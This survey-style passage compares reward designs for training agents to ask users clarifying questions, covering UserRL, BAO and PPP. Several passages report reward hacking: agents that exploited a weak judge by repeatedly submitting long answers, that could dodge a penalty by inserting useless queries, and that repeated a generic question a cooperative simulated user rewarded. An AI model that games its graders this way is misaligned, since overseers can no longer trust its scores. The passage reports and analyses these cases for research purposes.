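*UserRL* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses eight environments, called gyms, whereas Zhao and colleagues kept to one kind of work. Agents were trained on five of the gyms and tested on the other three.

| Gym | What the agent has to do | Use |
|---|---|---|
| TravelGym | Find out a traveler's preferences and choose suitable bookings | Training and testing |
| TauGym | Serve a customer from τ-bench | Training and testing |
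| TurtleGym | Uncover the hidden twist in a strange story | Training and testing |
| FunctionGym | Work out a secret rule for combining numbers | Training and testing |
| PersuadeGym | Argue the user out of an opinion | Training and testing |
| IntentionGym | Ask about details missing from a vague request | Testing only |
| TelepathyGym | Guess what the user is thinking of from yes-or-no answers | Testing only |
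| SearchGym | Answer factual questions with a web search | Testing only |

All eight share one tool with up to three options. "Action" usually sends the user a message, "Search" looks something up, and "Answer" submits a solution. In TauGym, the agent uses "Answer" to call the shop's or airline's own tools.

UserRL does not rely on task success alone, because several of its gyms also give rewards during the rollout. TravelGym gives 0.2 for a question that brings out a preference and 1 for choosing the best option. In TelepathyGym, questions earn nothing and only a correct guess earns 1. Qian and colleagues had to decide how to combine these rewards into one score for the rollout and how to divide the credit among its turns.

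Their first way of scoring a rollout is to add up its rewards. The second also adds them up, but discounts later ones:

R = r_1 + γ r_2 + γ² r_3 + …, with γ = 0.8.

A correct guess in TelepathyGym on turn 3 is then worth 0.8² = 0.64, and one on turn 6 is worth 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33. The plain sum gives both a value of 1. Discounting therefore provides a signal even when every rollout succeeds, because a needless question delays the reward. Discounting penalizes a needless tool call just as much. Later experiments on these tasks penalized requests to the user specifically.

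Qian and colleagues considered four ways to assign credit to the turns in a rollout. The first, as in ordinary GRPO, credits all turns equally. The second gives each turn only its own reward, which made training collapse. In TelepathyGym, for example, a useful question earns 0 even when it leads to a correct guess. Its score therefore falls below the group's average, and training makes such questions less likely. The third credits each turn with its own reward plus the discounted rewards that follow. The fourth rescales rewards from 0–1 to 0.5–1, so a turn with no reward still gets some credit.

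The table shows average scores for the combinations they tested in full, using 4B and 8B versions of Qwen3.

| Credit for each turn | Score for the rollout | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | Discounted | 0.527 | 0.565 |
| Rescaled reward | Discounted | 0.515 | 0.534 |
| Own and later rewards | Discounted | 0.490 | 0.554 |
| Equal | Plain sum | 0.466 | 0.508 |

The untrained 4B model scored 0.293, and an untrained 32B model scored 0.313. When each turn received equal credit, discounting raised the average by about 0.06 at both sizes. The more elaborate ways of crediting turns did no better than equal credit.

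These averages depend heavily on TravelGym, which supplies 471 of the 1,010 test tasks. The best 4B model's score there rose from 0.14 to 0.51. In TauGym, which is closest to ordinary work with tools, the 8B model did best with the plain sum, scoring 0.212 against 0.182 for equal credit and discounting. The difference is only five tasks out of 165, but it doesn't support discounting in customer service.

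IntentionGym directly tests whether an agent can ask for details missing from a vague request. Its scores can exceed 1 because they add up the rewards for each missing detail the agent uncovers. The best 4B model improved only from 1.74 to 1.81, and the untrained 32B model scored 1.83. Training in the other gyms seems to have added little to this skill, though the untrained models were already fairly good at it and the test had only 40 tasks.

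Training did help agents benefit from longer conversations. In conversations of up to 16 turns, the untrained 4B model earned its last reward after an average of 2.3 turns, and the best trained version after 6.1.

The supervised start made a large difference here too. Qian and colleagues first trained the models to imitate 1,000 of the best conversations in which GPT-4o played both agent and user. Without this stage, reinforcement learning leveled off early at lower scores, and in some gyms the supervised start more than doubled the final score. When Kong and colleagues repeated the equal-credit, discounted method without a supervised stage, conversations became shorter from the beginning of training, and the agents often answered before they had enough information.

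Finally, Qian and colleagues compared simulated users. A full training run needed about 4 million user replies, so they normally trained with Qwen3-32B, which is cheaper to run, and kept GPT-4o for testing. Agents trained with GPT-4o generally scored higher, but because GPT-4o also played the user in the tests, these agents may have learned its habits as well as better ways to ask. Agents trained with Qwen3-32B still worked well with GPT-4o, and all the scores in the table above come from them.

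### Which step gets the credit

Ordinary GRPO gives every step of a rollout the same advantage, although the steps may have contributed very differently to the result. Working out which steps deserve the reward is called the credit assignment problem. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of methods for solving it, notes that an agent's rollout can last 10 to more than 100 turns. In one programming setup, the average was about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. If the agent makes one wrong tool call on turn 3 and the task fails, dozens of correct actions after it get the same penalty as the mistake.

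Suppose in one date-parsing rollout the agent asks on turn 3 which dates fail, needlessly reads the same file twice on turn 10, and then writes a correct patch. With the advantages from the worked example, the question and the repeated reading both get +1.29. In another rollout the agent asks the same question and gets the same answer, but makes a careless mistake in the patch on turn 40, so the question gets −0.77. Kong and colleagues call this an "honorable failure", because the agent found out what it needed and failed only in writing the patch.

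Over many rollouts such errors tend to average out, because good questions occur more often in successes than in failures. But this takes more rollouts when the rest of the task is difficult. Suppose the 60% and 90% from the earlier example are instead the agent's chances of understanding the request, and it then writes a working patch only one time in five. Its success rate is now 12% when it guesses and 18% when it asks. The question is as informative as before, but detecting its benefit with the same statistical confidence takes about 19 times as many rollouts.

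Subtracting a penalty for each question from the final reward does not solve this. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* (2026) uses such a reward for medical decisions and points out that the model still does not learn which request changed its decision. Training may then favor an agent that decides after one question, because this works well enough in common cases.

An alternative is to reward individual turns, but poorly chosen rewards can teach the wrong behavior. Modecrua and colleagues gave an airline agent 1 point for a correct action, 0.3 for looking something up, and −0.1 for an error. It solved 54% of the test tasks, compared with 68% when it was rewarded only for the final outcome. Lookups were equally common in successful and failed rollouts, so rewarding them did not favor success. In failed rollouts, the penalty for failing also outweighed the small bonus,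 which discouraged even necessary lookups. However, Modecrua and colleagues attribute about 70% of the 14-point gap to a lower learning rate rather than to the rewards. When they set the reward for lookups to zero and penalized incorrect changes to the database, the agent reached 69.5%, slightly better than with the outcome reward.

A reward for every question would have the same weakness, because it would reward useless questions as much as useful ones. Other methods judge each step against a written record of the task's state, or measure information gain. Kong and colleagues reward a turn according to how much the reply changes the probability of the agent's next action, and Li and colleagues according to how much it raises a fixed model's probability of the correct answer. Rewarding information gain can credit a good question even when the task later fails, but only if the agent asks it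 in at least one rollout in the group.

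## Charging a price for each request to the user

Outcome reward reinforces a needless question whenever the task succeeds. The simplest correction is to subtract a price for each request. Yao and colleagues write the quantity to maximize, averaged over rollouts, as

R(τ) − w · U(τ),

where R is the task reward, U is the number of user-involved actions, and w is the price of one such action. If success is worth 1 and w is 0.1, an agent that succeeds after two requests earns 0.8, and an agent that fails after two requests earns −0.2.

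A good argument for a fixed price is that it is a standard substitute for maximizing success within a budget of requests. A developer who can accept one request per task on average can adjust w until the agent makes that many, and the agent will then tend to use its requests where they help most. *Ask Your Advisor* (Sowietzki, Holter and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about consultations between models. It trained a small controller to decide when a cheap model should consult a stronger one, and charged the controller the same amount for each consultation. On 50 programming tasks, the cheap model solved 18% alone and the stronger one 62%. With the controller, the cheap model solved 48% for about half of what the stronger model cost.

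### One price for two tasks

With this reward, w replaces q in the earlier calculation, so asking is worthwhile only when the expected gain exceeds w. Consider the date-parsing repair again, along with the harder version in which the agent writes a working patch only one time in five. Suppose the agent could also ask a minor question about how to display errors after learning which dates fail.

| Question | Routine repair | Gain | Hard repair | Gain |
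|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which dates fail? | 60% → 90% | 0.30 | 12% → 18% | 0.06 |
| How should errors be displayed? | 90% → 98% | 0.08 | 18% → 19.6% | 0.016 |

At a price of w = 0.07, the agent asks the minor question on the routine repair but does not ask the essential one on the hard repair. It would ask the essential question only at a price below 0.06 and skip the minor one only at a price above 0.08, so no single price works for both tasks.

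The agent's choice is right if success is equally valuable in both tasks, since a gain of eight points is then worth more than a gain of six. But developers often give every task a reward of 1, whatever it is worth to the user. The gains also change during training. An agent that cannot yet write the hard patch learns not to ask about it. Once its programming improves, the question becomes worth up to 0.30, but by then the agent may have stopped asking it altogether.

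Hard tasks may also need more requests, a point Ye, Yao and colleagues (2026) make about tool calls in *CARE-PO*. At w = 0.1, an agent that succeeds after ten necessary calls earns 0, the same as one that fails without making any. *CARE-PO* instead divides the number of calls by an estimate, made before training, of how many the task needs, so one call counts as a third on a three-call task and a tenth on a ten-call task. It also multiplies the reward by an efficiency factor instead of subtracting a penalty, which keeps every failure below every success. On GAIA, a test of multi-step questions that require tools, a 9-billion-parameter model's score rose from 40.2% to 43.8% while its calls per question fell from 8.3 to 4.4. The agents in these experiments did not ask users anything, but the same correction could apply to tasks with a known number of blockers.

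### How GRPO can cancel the price

GRPO creates a further difficulty. When every rollout in a group fails, R is 0 throughout and the rewards differ only by −wU. The advantage of rollout i is then

A_i = (w · mean(U) − w · U_i) / (w · std(U)) = (mean(U) − U_i) / std(U).

When every rollout in a group fails, the price w cancels out, so training reinforces the rollouts with the fewest requests just as strongly at w = 0.001 as at w = 0.5. The agent then learns to ask fewer questions while still failing. The price also cancels out when every rollout succeeds, but there the effect is useful because it removes questions that the agent did not need. Groups in which every rollout fails are common when a small model attempts hard tasks, so lowering w would do little to stop the model from learning to ask less on those tasks. Discarding these groups before applying the price would remove this pressure.

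An efficiency reward can nearly eliminate an action. Ye and colleagues trained a 27B model with an earlier method that rewards correct rollouts for using fewer tool calls. After step 300, the model made 0.01 calls per rollout. The 4B and 9B models did not collapse this way.

### Attempts to tune the price

A linear price can work when the decision is simple. In *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a 9B model to answer factual questions. Some were ambiguous, such as how many national basketball championships Louisville has won, which could refer to the men's or the women's team. The model could ask a simulated user at most one clarifying question, and its prompt stated the price. With a correct answer worth 100 points, the model asked on 55% of ambiguous queries when asking was free, 43% when the price was 2 points,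 and 18% when it was 20. It also adjusted sensibly to prices not seen in training.

To avoid reinforcing lucky guesses, Berant and colleagues calculated the average reward for guessing and for asking across all possible meanings of each query at each price. They then trained only on the course of action with the highest average. Ordinary GRPO does not correct for lucky guesses in this way.

Yao and colleagues had less success in longer tasks. They trained agents with three unreported values of w and found that tuning it did not improve the trade-off between task success and reliance on the user. A higher price could reduce user involvement, but it would not make the requests more useful and risked lowering success. They attribute the poor trade-off to the agents seldom connecting one turn with the next, for example by using a reply to choose a better question.

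*Collaborative Theory of Mind* (Zeng, Das and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern with an 8B model and a simulated user. In coding conversations, penalizing the model slightly for the user's effort cut user replies from 2.98 to 2.57, but the share of tests passed fell from 54.4% to 51.1%. Zeng and colleagues also trained the model to predict the user's reaction to a draft and revise the draft before showing it. With the penalty in place, this training cut replies from 2.78 to 2.57 and raised the share of tests passed from 47.0% to 51.1%. Each change in score is close to the margin of error, though prediction training raised the score in all six comparisons across coding, mathematics and writing.

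A developer can also increase the penalty with each question the agent asks. *Ask or Answer* (Song, Anik and colleagues, 2026) does this for conversations about health misinformation.

### Behavioral Agentic Optimization

Yao and colleagues' own method, Behavioral Agentic Optimization (BAO), drops the general penalty on U. It first trains the agent to imitate better behavior, then applies reinforcement learning with two small, specific penalties. They tested it on three of the UserRL gyms: FunctionGym, TelepathyGym and TurtleGym. In these experiments, a user-involved action means submitting an answer for the user to check. Queries for information count as environment actions.

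For the imitation stage, GPT-4o wrote example conversations under instructions to practice memory and planning habits. For memory, the agent keeps a short list of hypotheses, crosses some off after each reply, and abandons its main idea when the user rejects an answer. For planning, it keeps track of its remaining turns, asks questions that can rule out a whole class of explanations, and waits to answer until it can state its explanation concretely.

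In one TurtleGym story, a respected employee cleans up piles of excrement at work every day. The agent has to discover that he is a programmer and the excrement is old, badly written code. In the published example, the agent lists possible explanations, drops those that the replies contradict, and uses a turn to ask whether the phrase is a pun before it submits its answer. The imitation stage needed only 80 to 199 such conversations per gym.

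In the reinforcement learning stage, the first penalty applies when the agent submits two answers in a row:

r_t ← r_t − λ_ans, if the actions at turns t and t − 1 both involve the user.

In the main experiments, λ_ans was 0.002, while a correct answer earned 1. The penalty was meant to make the agent look for new information after a rejection. But it depends only on the order of the actions, so an agent can avoid it by making a useless query between submissions.

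The second penalty applies when the agent fails before using all its turns, often because long reasoning has exhausted its token limit. If the limit is T turns and the agent stops after T′, each turn's reward changes by

r_t ← r_t − λ_think · (T − T′) / T′.

The early-failure penalty, summed over the T′ turns, is λ_think · (T − T′). With λ_think = 0.01, an agent that fails after 5 of 15 turns loses 0.1. The early-failure penalty also counteracts a side effect of the per-request penalty, which makes a quick failure score better than a failure after several questions.

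BAO gives each turn its own advantage. Like one of the UserRL variants, it credits turn t with G_t, the turn's own reward plus the discounted rewards that follow (γ = 0.8):

A_t = (G_t − mean(R)) / std(R),

where R is the undiscounted total for each rollout in the group. Suppose all eight rollouts fail after using every turn, and in four of them the agent submits two answers in a row once. The totals are 0 and −0.002, with a mean of −0.001 and a standard deviation of 0.001. The second submission of each pair has an advantage of −1, the first has −0.6, and the turn before that has −0.28. Every turn after the pair has +1, as does every turn in the other four rollouts. A penalty of 0.002 can therefore have about as much force as the difference between success and failure in another group, and most of it falls on the turns responsible.

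Discounting also reduces the credit for information obtained early. If three of eight rollouts succeed, a query nine turns before a success gets an advantage of about −0.50, compared with +1.29 under ordinary GRPO. The same query in a failed rollout gets −0.77 under both methods. Sowietzki and colleagues avoided discounting for a related reason. It would shrink the reward for eventual success relative to the immediate penalty for a consultation, and so push consultations later.

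### Results for the two model sizes

Yao and colleagues trained Qwen3 models of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters with BAO and with UserRL, using the same amount of data for each. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved within one or two submissions and the involvement rate, the share of an agent's actions that were submissions. For TurtleGym, the percentages are average scores, because a partly correct explanation earns partial credit.

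| Gym and model | One submission: UserRL | One: BAO | Two submissions: UserRL | Two: BAO | Involvement: UserRL | Involvement: BAO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FunctionGym, 1.7B | 15.4 | 19.2 | 26.9 | 32.1 | 0.32 | 0.21 |
| FunctionGym, 4B | 24.4 | 26.9 | 41.0 | 53.5 | 0.38 | 0.21 |
| TelepathyGym, 1.7B | 26.8 | 56.1 | 26.8 | 58.5 | 0.65 | 0.16 |
| TelepathyGym, 4B | 48.8 | 51.2 | 51.2 | 65.9 | 0.43 | 0.19 |
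| TurtleGym, 1.7B | 4.8 | 5.6 | 5.1 | 6.7 | 0.77 | 0.30 |
| TurtleGym, 4B | 4.2 | 10.6 | 5.6 | 11.3 | 0.76 | 0.29 |

BAO did better in every comparison, but some of the differences are tiny. The test sets contain 78, 41 and 48 tasks. With one submission, the 4B model leads by two tasks in FunctionGym and one in TelepathyGym. The improvement with two submissions is more convincing, at about ten tasks in FunctionGym and six in TelepathyGym. Without this training, GPT-5, released in 2025, did better than either trained model in FunctionGym, solving 50.0% of tasks with one submission and 69.2% with two, at an involvement rate of 0.14.

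The involvement rate is also an imperfect measure of the burden on the user. Three submissions give a rate of 0.38 in 8 turns and 0.21 in 14. An agent could therefore match the 4B model's whole improvement in FunctionGym by making more queries, without submitting fewer answers. The penalty for stopping early encourages longer rollouts, so it probably accounts for some of the fall in the rate.

To separate the two parts of BAO, Yao and colleagues trained models without the habits and models without the penalties.

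| Gym and model | No habits: one submission | Two | Involvement | No penalties: one submission | Two | Involvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FunctionGym, 1.7B | 14.1 | 21.8 | 0.24 | 23.1 | 29.5 | 0.43 |
| FunctionGym, 4B | 24.4 | 37.2 | 0.25 | 33.3 | 46.2 | 0.38 |
| TelepathyGym, 1.7B | 43.9 | 48.8 | 0.16 | 17.1 | 19.5 | 0.69 |
| TelepathyGym, 4B | 48.8 | 53.7 | 0.15 | 39.0 | 43.9 | 0.53 |
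| TurtleGym, 1.7B | 6.2 | 6.6 | 0.38 | 5.9 | 6.3 | 0.91 |
| TurtleGym, 4B | 8.0 | 9.8 | 0.34 | 7.3 | 7.5 | 0.87 |

Removing the penalties raised the involvement rate in all six cases. In TelepathyGym it also lowered success, so the penalties improved both objectives there. In FunctionGym, however, the models trained without penalties were more often correct on their first answer (33.3% against 26.9% for the 4B model). Leaving out the habits lowered success in every case except the 1.7B model in TurtleGym, where the difference was negligible.

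In FunctionGym, training only the memory habits gave the highest success when the agent could keep submitting until its turns ran out, while the planning habits improved its first answer. Raising λ_ans from 0.0005 to 0.005 lowered the 4B model's involvement rate from 0.24 to 0.21 and its success with unlimited submissions from 73.1% to 66.7%, so even this narrower penalty trades some success for less involvement. The habits did not depend on a strong teacher, since BAO kept a large lead over UserRL in TelepathyGym when GPT-4o-mini wrote the examples.

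### Exploiting the judge in TurtleGym

During training in TurtleGym, Qwen3-8B both simulated the user and judged the agent's explanations. Yao and colleagues found that agents learned to submit long answers repeatedly, which sometimes led the judge to reveal parts of the hidden story or credit points that the answer did not contain. This tactic stopped working in the tests, where GPT-4o replaced Qwen3-8B in both roles.

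The 4B model trained with UserRL kept 15.4% of its training reward in the tests, while the BAO model kept 57.5%. The UserRL model scored higher than the BAO model in training but lower in the tests. BAO's first penalty discourages repeated submission, which probably explains part of the difference. Some of the BAO model's 42.5% loss may come from stricter marking by GPT-4o, which would lower an honest agent's score too.

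A better judge might have helped UserRL considerably. Qian and colleagues trained a 4B model with the larger Qwen3-32B as the simulated user, and it scored 18.4% in TurtleGym. Yao and colleagues' UserRL model scored 5.9% and their BAO model 11.3%. Both projects used GPT-4o in the tests. They differed in other ways, including the amount of imitation data, but BAO's lead in this gym may owe much to a weak UserRL baseline.

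### Submitting answers and asking questions

The main limit on this evidence is that the count leaves out some questions to the user. In TelepathyGym and TurtleGym, the agent uses the "Action" option to ask the simulated user yes-or-no questions, which Yao and colleagues classify as environment actions. If they had counted these questions as user involvement, every agent would have had a rate of 1 in both gyms. BAO's lower rate there means that these yes-or-no questions made up a larger share of the conversation. In FunctionGym, a program answers the queries, so they are closer to ordinary tool calls.

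The experiments show that small models can learn to gather evidence before asking someone to check a guess. A coding agent with the same habit would run more tests before handing over a patch. The experiments do not show that BAO reduces unnecessary clarifying questions, although Yao and colleagues' summary for general readers describes the problem as agents asking too many or too few questions. None of the penalties applied to unnecessary clarifying questions, and BAO may have increased their number.

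Applying the same penalty to clarifying questions could also backfire. A developer who has just explained which dates fail may be happy to answer a second question immediately. An agent that loses reward for asking twice in a row would have a reason to run a pointless search between the questions.

Berant and colleagues' experiment is better evidence about clarifying questions, but it allowed only one per query. Zeng and colleagues let their agent choose between asking a question and showing a draft. After training, the agent asked no questions in mathematics, while questions made up 2.9% of its actions in coding and 32.7% in writing, where the request left most of the document unspecified. Adding a bonus that kept questions frequent lowered the task score in all three. If showing a draft reveals the user's wishes well enough, an agent may learn to let the user correct its work instead of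 asking first. A penalty based only on the number of turns is the same for both, even if answering the question takes the user five seconds and reviewing the draft takes ten minutes.

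## Pricing questions by the effort they demand

Sun and colleagues' training method, published in November 2025, penalizes each question according to how much work it gives the user, rather than by a flat amount. It consists of UserVille, a training environment with simulated users, and PPP (Productive, Proactive, Personalized), a reward and training procedure. Productivity means task success, proactivity means asking useful questions that are easy to answer, and personalization means asking them the way a particular user prefers.

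### From precise requests to vague ones

UserVille uses two kinds of task: fixing software bugs and answering research questions that require many searches. A language model rewrites each request, instructed to keep at most one key detail and remove or generalize the rest. The average bug report shrinks from 193.8 words to 11.4, and the average research question from 97.1 to 17.8.

One research question describes a child who was reported missing several times between 2014 and 2018. It gives the child's age each time, mentions two other missing teenagers, and asks what color shirt the child was wearing at the last disappearance. The vague version asks only what color shirt "they" were wearing when they went missing in 2018.

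Pu and colleagues rated each piece of a request to choose which ones to remove. Sun and colleagues' rewriting is simpler and removes nearly everything, so the agent can almost always gain something by asking a question, but it gets little practice with requests that are only slightly incomplete.

The agent has its usual tools plus ask_user, and a language model rates the effort each question requires from the user as low, medium or high. Asking which dates fail would presumably count as low effort, and asking the developer to debug the parser as high.

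Whether a question counts as low-effort depends on what the simulated user can see. In the bug described at the start, the agent asked which sequence of operations had produced a confusing error message. The simulated user replied with three exact steps, one of which overrode an internal software setting. The question counted as low-effort because the steps were in the full report. A person who encountered the error last week might have to reproduce it before answering.

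### Twenty preferences

Each simulated user also has one of 20 preferences about questions. Some preferences affect the user's replies as well as the reward. For example, a user who accepts only multiple-choice questions answers "I don't know" to any other kind. The agent trains with the 12 preferences below.

| What the user wants | Effect on the reward |
|---|---|
| Nothing in particular; or is a professional who can answer technical questions | None |
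| Short questions; detailed questions; simple questions for an amateur; or questions only after the agent has tried by itself | −0.1 for each question that breaks the rule |
| Multiple-choice questions; or one question at a time | −0.5 for each question that breaks the rule |
| At least three questions | −1 for each one missing |
| No questions; questions only at the beginning; or all questions in a single turn | −1 if the agent breaks the rule |

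Sun and colleagues kept the other eight for testing. These users want, for instance, questions in Italian, in capital letters, without commas, or with a joke.

Some of these penalties are as large as the whole reward for the task. If a user wants no questions, an agent that asks one and then solves the task perfectly scores about the same as one that fails. The agent therefore has to guess what this user wants, no matter how vague the request is.

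### The reward for a rollout

The total reward is

R = R_task + R_effort + R_pref,

where R_task is the task score and R_pref comes from the table above. The effort term is +0.05 if all the agent's questions are low-effort. Otherwise it is −0.1 for each medium-effort question and −0.5 for each high-effort one. The bonus is meant to encourage necessary questions, so the calculations here give it only to agents that ask at least one.

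Sun and colleagues chose these values after preliminary experiments, which show why the reward needs both a bonus and penalties.

| Effort term | Questions per task | Good questions per task | Share that were good |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.65 | 2.39 | 51.4% |
| Penalties only | 0.81 | 0.72 | 89.6% |
| Penalties and bonus | 1.10 | 1.02 | 92.7% |

The penalties removed 96% of the bad questions, but also 70% of the good ones. Adding the bonus restored about 0.3 good questions per task without bringing back bad ones.

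In the main programming task, the agent names the functions that a repair would have to change. Its score is F1, which combines the share of named functions that are correct (precision, P) with the share of correct functions that it named (recall, C):

F1 = 2PC / (P + C).

If two functions need changing and the agent names both plus a third, P is 2/3, C is 1, and F1 is 0.8.

Suppose an agent attempts one such task four times for a user who prefers short questions.

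| What the agent does | R_task | R_effort | R_pref | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks one short, low-effort question and names the right functions | 1 | +0.05 | 0 | 1.05 |
| Asks nothing and gets a partly correct result | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Asks a short low-effort question and a long high-effort one, and names the right functions | 1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | 0.40 |
| Asks two medium-effort questions and a high-effort one, all short, and names only wrong functions | 0 | −0.7 | 0 | −0.70 |

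The partly correct guess scores higher than the perfect result that required a long, demanding question. A flat penalty of 0.1 per question would have reversed the ranking, with the guess scoring 0.5 and the perfect result 0.8.

### What clipping does to the bonus and penalties

PPP trains with a variant of GRPO, so it compares rollouts of the same task. Zhou (2026), in *On the Quest of User-Effective AI Agents*, a talk by one of Sun's co-authors, gives the advantage as

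A_i = (clip(R_i, 0, 1) − mean(R)) / std(R).

The clip function replaces any reward below 0 with 0 and any above 1 with 1. As printed, the formula clips only the rollout's own reward, not the rewards used to compute the mean and standard deviation. Suppose four rollouts all fail, and two of them include a high-effort question. Their rewards are 0, 0, −0.5 and −0.5, with a mean of −0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.25. After clipping, each rollout's own reward is 0, so all four have an advantage of +1 and training would reinforce every failure. The intended method is probably to clip all the rewards before computing the mean and standard deviation. With that method, the four rollouts in the table have rewards of 1, 0.50, 0.40 and 0, and advantages of about +1.47, +0.07, −0.21 and −1.33.

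On either reading, a rollout with a perfect task score gains nothing from the bonus, because 1.05 becomes 1. This is sensible, since an agent that can already solve a task perfectly without asking has no reason to add an easy question.

Clipping also removes the penalties from rollouts that fail completely, so the fourth agent in the table scores no lower than one that failed without asking anything. A failed rollout with one low-effort question still scores 0.05. If the other seven rollouts in its group of eight score 0, its advantage is about +2.65. On tasks the agent cannot yet solve, PPP can therefore strongly encourage easy questions, whereas a flat penalty per question pushes the agent to stop asking.

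The effect on tasks that the agent sometimes solves is less obvious. Suppose a task is scored 1 or 0 and the agent succeeds with probability p after asking m medium-effort questions. Failures score 0 after clipping, so the penalty matters only when the agent succeeds, and the expected reward is

p × (1 − 0.1m).

The penalty now multiplies the chance of success, much like the efficiency factor in *CARE-PO*. This solves the earlier problem with the routine and hard repairs, where no flat penalty made the agent ask the essential question in both repairs and skip the minor one. If both questions are medium-effort, the expected rewards are as follows.

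| Questions asked | Routine repair | Hard repair |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.120 |
| Which dates fail? | 0.81 | 0.162 |
| Which dates fail, and how to display errors | 0.78 | 0.157 |

In both repairs, the agent does best by asking only which dates fail. Without clipping, that question would be worth 0.18 − 0.10 = 0.08 in the hard repair, less than the 0.12 for guessing.

The disadvantage is that the expected penalty for a demanding question becomes very small when success is unlikely. A high-effort question halves the reward for success, so it is worthwhile whenever it more than doubles the agent's chance of success. Under this rule, an agent should take an hour of the user's time to raise its chance from 1% to 3%.

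### Results on finding the right functions

Sun and colleagues trained Seed-OSS-36B-Instruct, an open 36-billion-parameter model, using OpenAI's small GPT-5-Nano to simulate the user. They used 12 vague versions and one precise version of each training task. The test tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues with carefully checked descriptions.

Zhou gives approximate F1 scores before and after training, on a scale from 0 to 100.

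| Request | Can the agent ask? | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precise | No | 58.5 | 64.2 |
| Vague | No | 36.5 | 44.0 |
| Vague | Yes | 36.0 | 57.7 |

The after-training scores in the first two rows correspond to the 64.50 and 44.11 given at the start. The gap between them measures how much a vague request lowers the score, not the benefit of asking.

The last two rows show that benefit. Before training, the ability to ask made no useful difference, although the model asked questions on half of the vague tasks. After training, the ability to ask added 13.7 points, about two-thirds of what the trained model lost when the request became vague. Some of the overall improvement came from better work with the code, since training also added 7.5 points on vague requests when the model could not ask.

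The trained model scored 57.7 on the rewritten requests and 64.2 on the precise ones, so its questions did not recover everything the rewriting had removed. Zhou describes 57.7 as close to the score on precise requests, but compares it with the untrained model's 58.5.

The next table compares PPP with GPT-5, a leading model in 2025. The scores are averages over all 20 preferences on vague requests, with GPT-5-Nano as the user.

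| Measure | GPT-5 | PPP |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity (F1) | 55.8 | 56.3 |
| Proactivity | 36.6 | 75.6 |
| Personalization | 13.0 | 89.3 |

PPP barely leads GPT-5 on the task itself. One of Zhou's slides lists a gain of "21.6 F1" over GPT-5, but another calls the same number an average. PPP's large leads are on measures close to the reward it was trained on. The proactivity measure uses a separate pass-or-fail test for each task, so it does not depend on the values 0.05, 0.1 and 0.5. But the PPP model had still practiced asking easy questions, along with 12 of the 20 preferences, and GPT-5 had no such training. The comparison shows that a medium-sized model can learn these habits, but it does not show that GPT-5 could not.

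Sun and colleagues also trained versions of the agent that each lacked one part of the reward. Removing a part lowered the score it was meant to raise. Training on all three goals gave slightly lower proactivity and personalization than training for either one alone, but higher productivity. They argue that without the effort term, the agent sends many poor questions and neglects the gaps blocking its work.

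### How the agent's questions changed

Training raised the ask ratio, the share of tasks in which the agent asks at least one question, from 50% to 100% on vague bug reports and from 51% to 85% on vague research questions. The ratio stayed low on precise requests. The agent had therefore learned to ask selectively, even though only one in 13 versions of each training task was precise.

However, these two kinds of request are easy to tell apart. A typical vague bug report has 11 words and a precise one has 194, so length alone would nearly always be enough to distinguish them. Ordinary requests may be long and detailed but lack one crucial fact, and this comparison doesn't show whether the agent would notice that it was missing.

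The average number of questions on bug reports rose from 0.5 to 1.2 over about 200 training steps, and most of the new questions were low-effort. Medium-effort questions became more common at first and then declined, while high-effort ones stayed rare. The agent apparently learned first that asking helps and then which questions to ask. This order makes sense under the reward, because at first a medium-effort question is worth its 0.1 penalty if it prevents a wrong guess. Once the agent can get the same information with an easier question, it earns more reward by asking that one instead.

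When Sun and colleagues removed the effort term, the agent asked more and more medium- and high-effort questions. They call this agent lazy because it handed the user work it could have done itself. In a separate comparison, they trained an agent on task success alone. Its proactivity and personalization gradually worsened, while Zhou reports that its productivity stayed about the same as PPP's.

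This is the clearest evidence so far that training only on outcomes, which treats easy and demanding questions alike, can make an agent's questions worse. Li and colleagues' model asked almost no questions after such training, but it had asked almost none before, whereas Seed-OSS asked on half of the vague tasks before training.

Task success cannot replace the missing information about quality. Zhou and colleagues had people rate 495 customer-service conversations on eight aspects of quality, and the ratings were almost the same whether the automatic reward was 0 or 1.

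*Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) describes another way for questions to get worse. In preliminary training, a cooperative simulated user answered "Is there any additional information you would like to provide?" by revealing the next part of its hidden goal, and the agent soon learned to repeat such questions. The researchers fixed this by training with a stricter simulated user and testing with the ordinary one. An effort penalty alone might not have stopped the repetition, because a judge could easily rate such a question as low-effort.

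### New preferences, new users and full repairs

The PPP agent's average score also improved on the eight preferences it had not practiced. An agent trained without the preference term improved at first, but its score fell after about 100 steps. Its compliance with a request to put questions in JSON, a structured data format, dropped from about 1.00 to 0.30. All eight preferences concern the form or content of a question, so they do not test whether the agent can adapt to a new preference about when or how often to ask.

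Sun and colleagues then changed the simulated user without further training. The table gives the agent's scores with the original user and four others.

| Simulated user | Productivity | Proactivity | Personalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Nano (used in training) | 56.3 | 75.6 | 89.3 |
| GPT-5-Mini | 56.7 | 85.6 | 83.7 |
| GPT-5 | 58.1 | 89.5 | 83.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 56.7 | 86.9 | 95.9 |
| GPT-4o | 54.7 | 74.9 | 92.1 |

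Task performance hardly changed across the five models, so the agent had not merely learned GPT-5-Nano's habits. Sun and colleagues call the overall variation small, but proactivity varied by almost 15 points. All five models come from OpenAI and may share habits that people lack.

A simulated user that has been given a preference can still behave unlike a human in other ways. On 50 customer-service tasks, Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, express uncertainty and show frustration after errors. It became less likely to reveal everything at once, but it expressed too much uncertainty and showed no more emotion than before.

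Sun and colleagues also tested the agent on complete repairs, although they had trained it only to find the functions to change. On the first 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks with vague requests, its success rate rose from 0.29 to about 0.36, and the number of questions it asked rose from 0.10 to 1.8 per task. Most of these questions were low-effort, and the more demanding ones again increased, then declined. On the precise versions of the tasks, its success rate fell from 0.558 to about 0.530.

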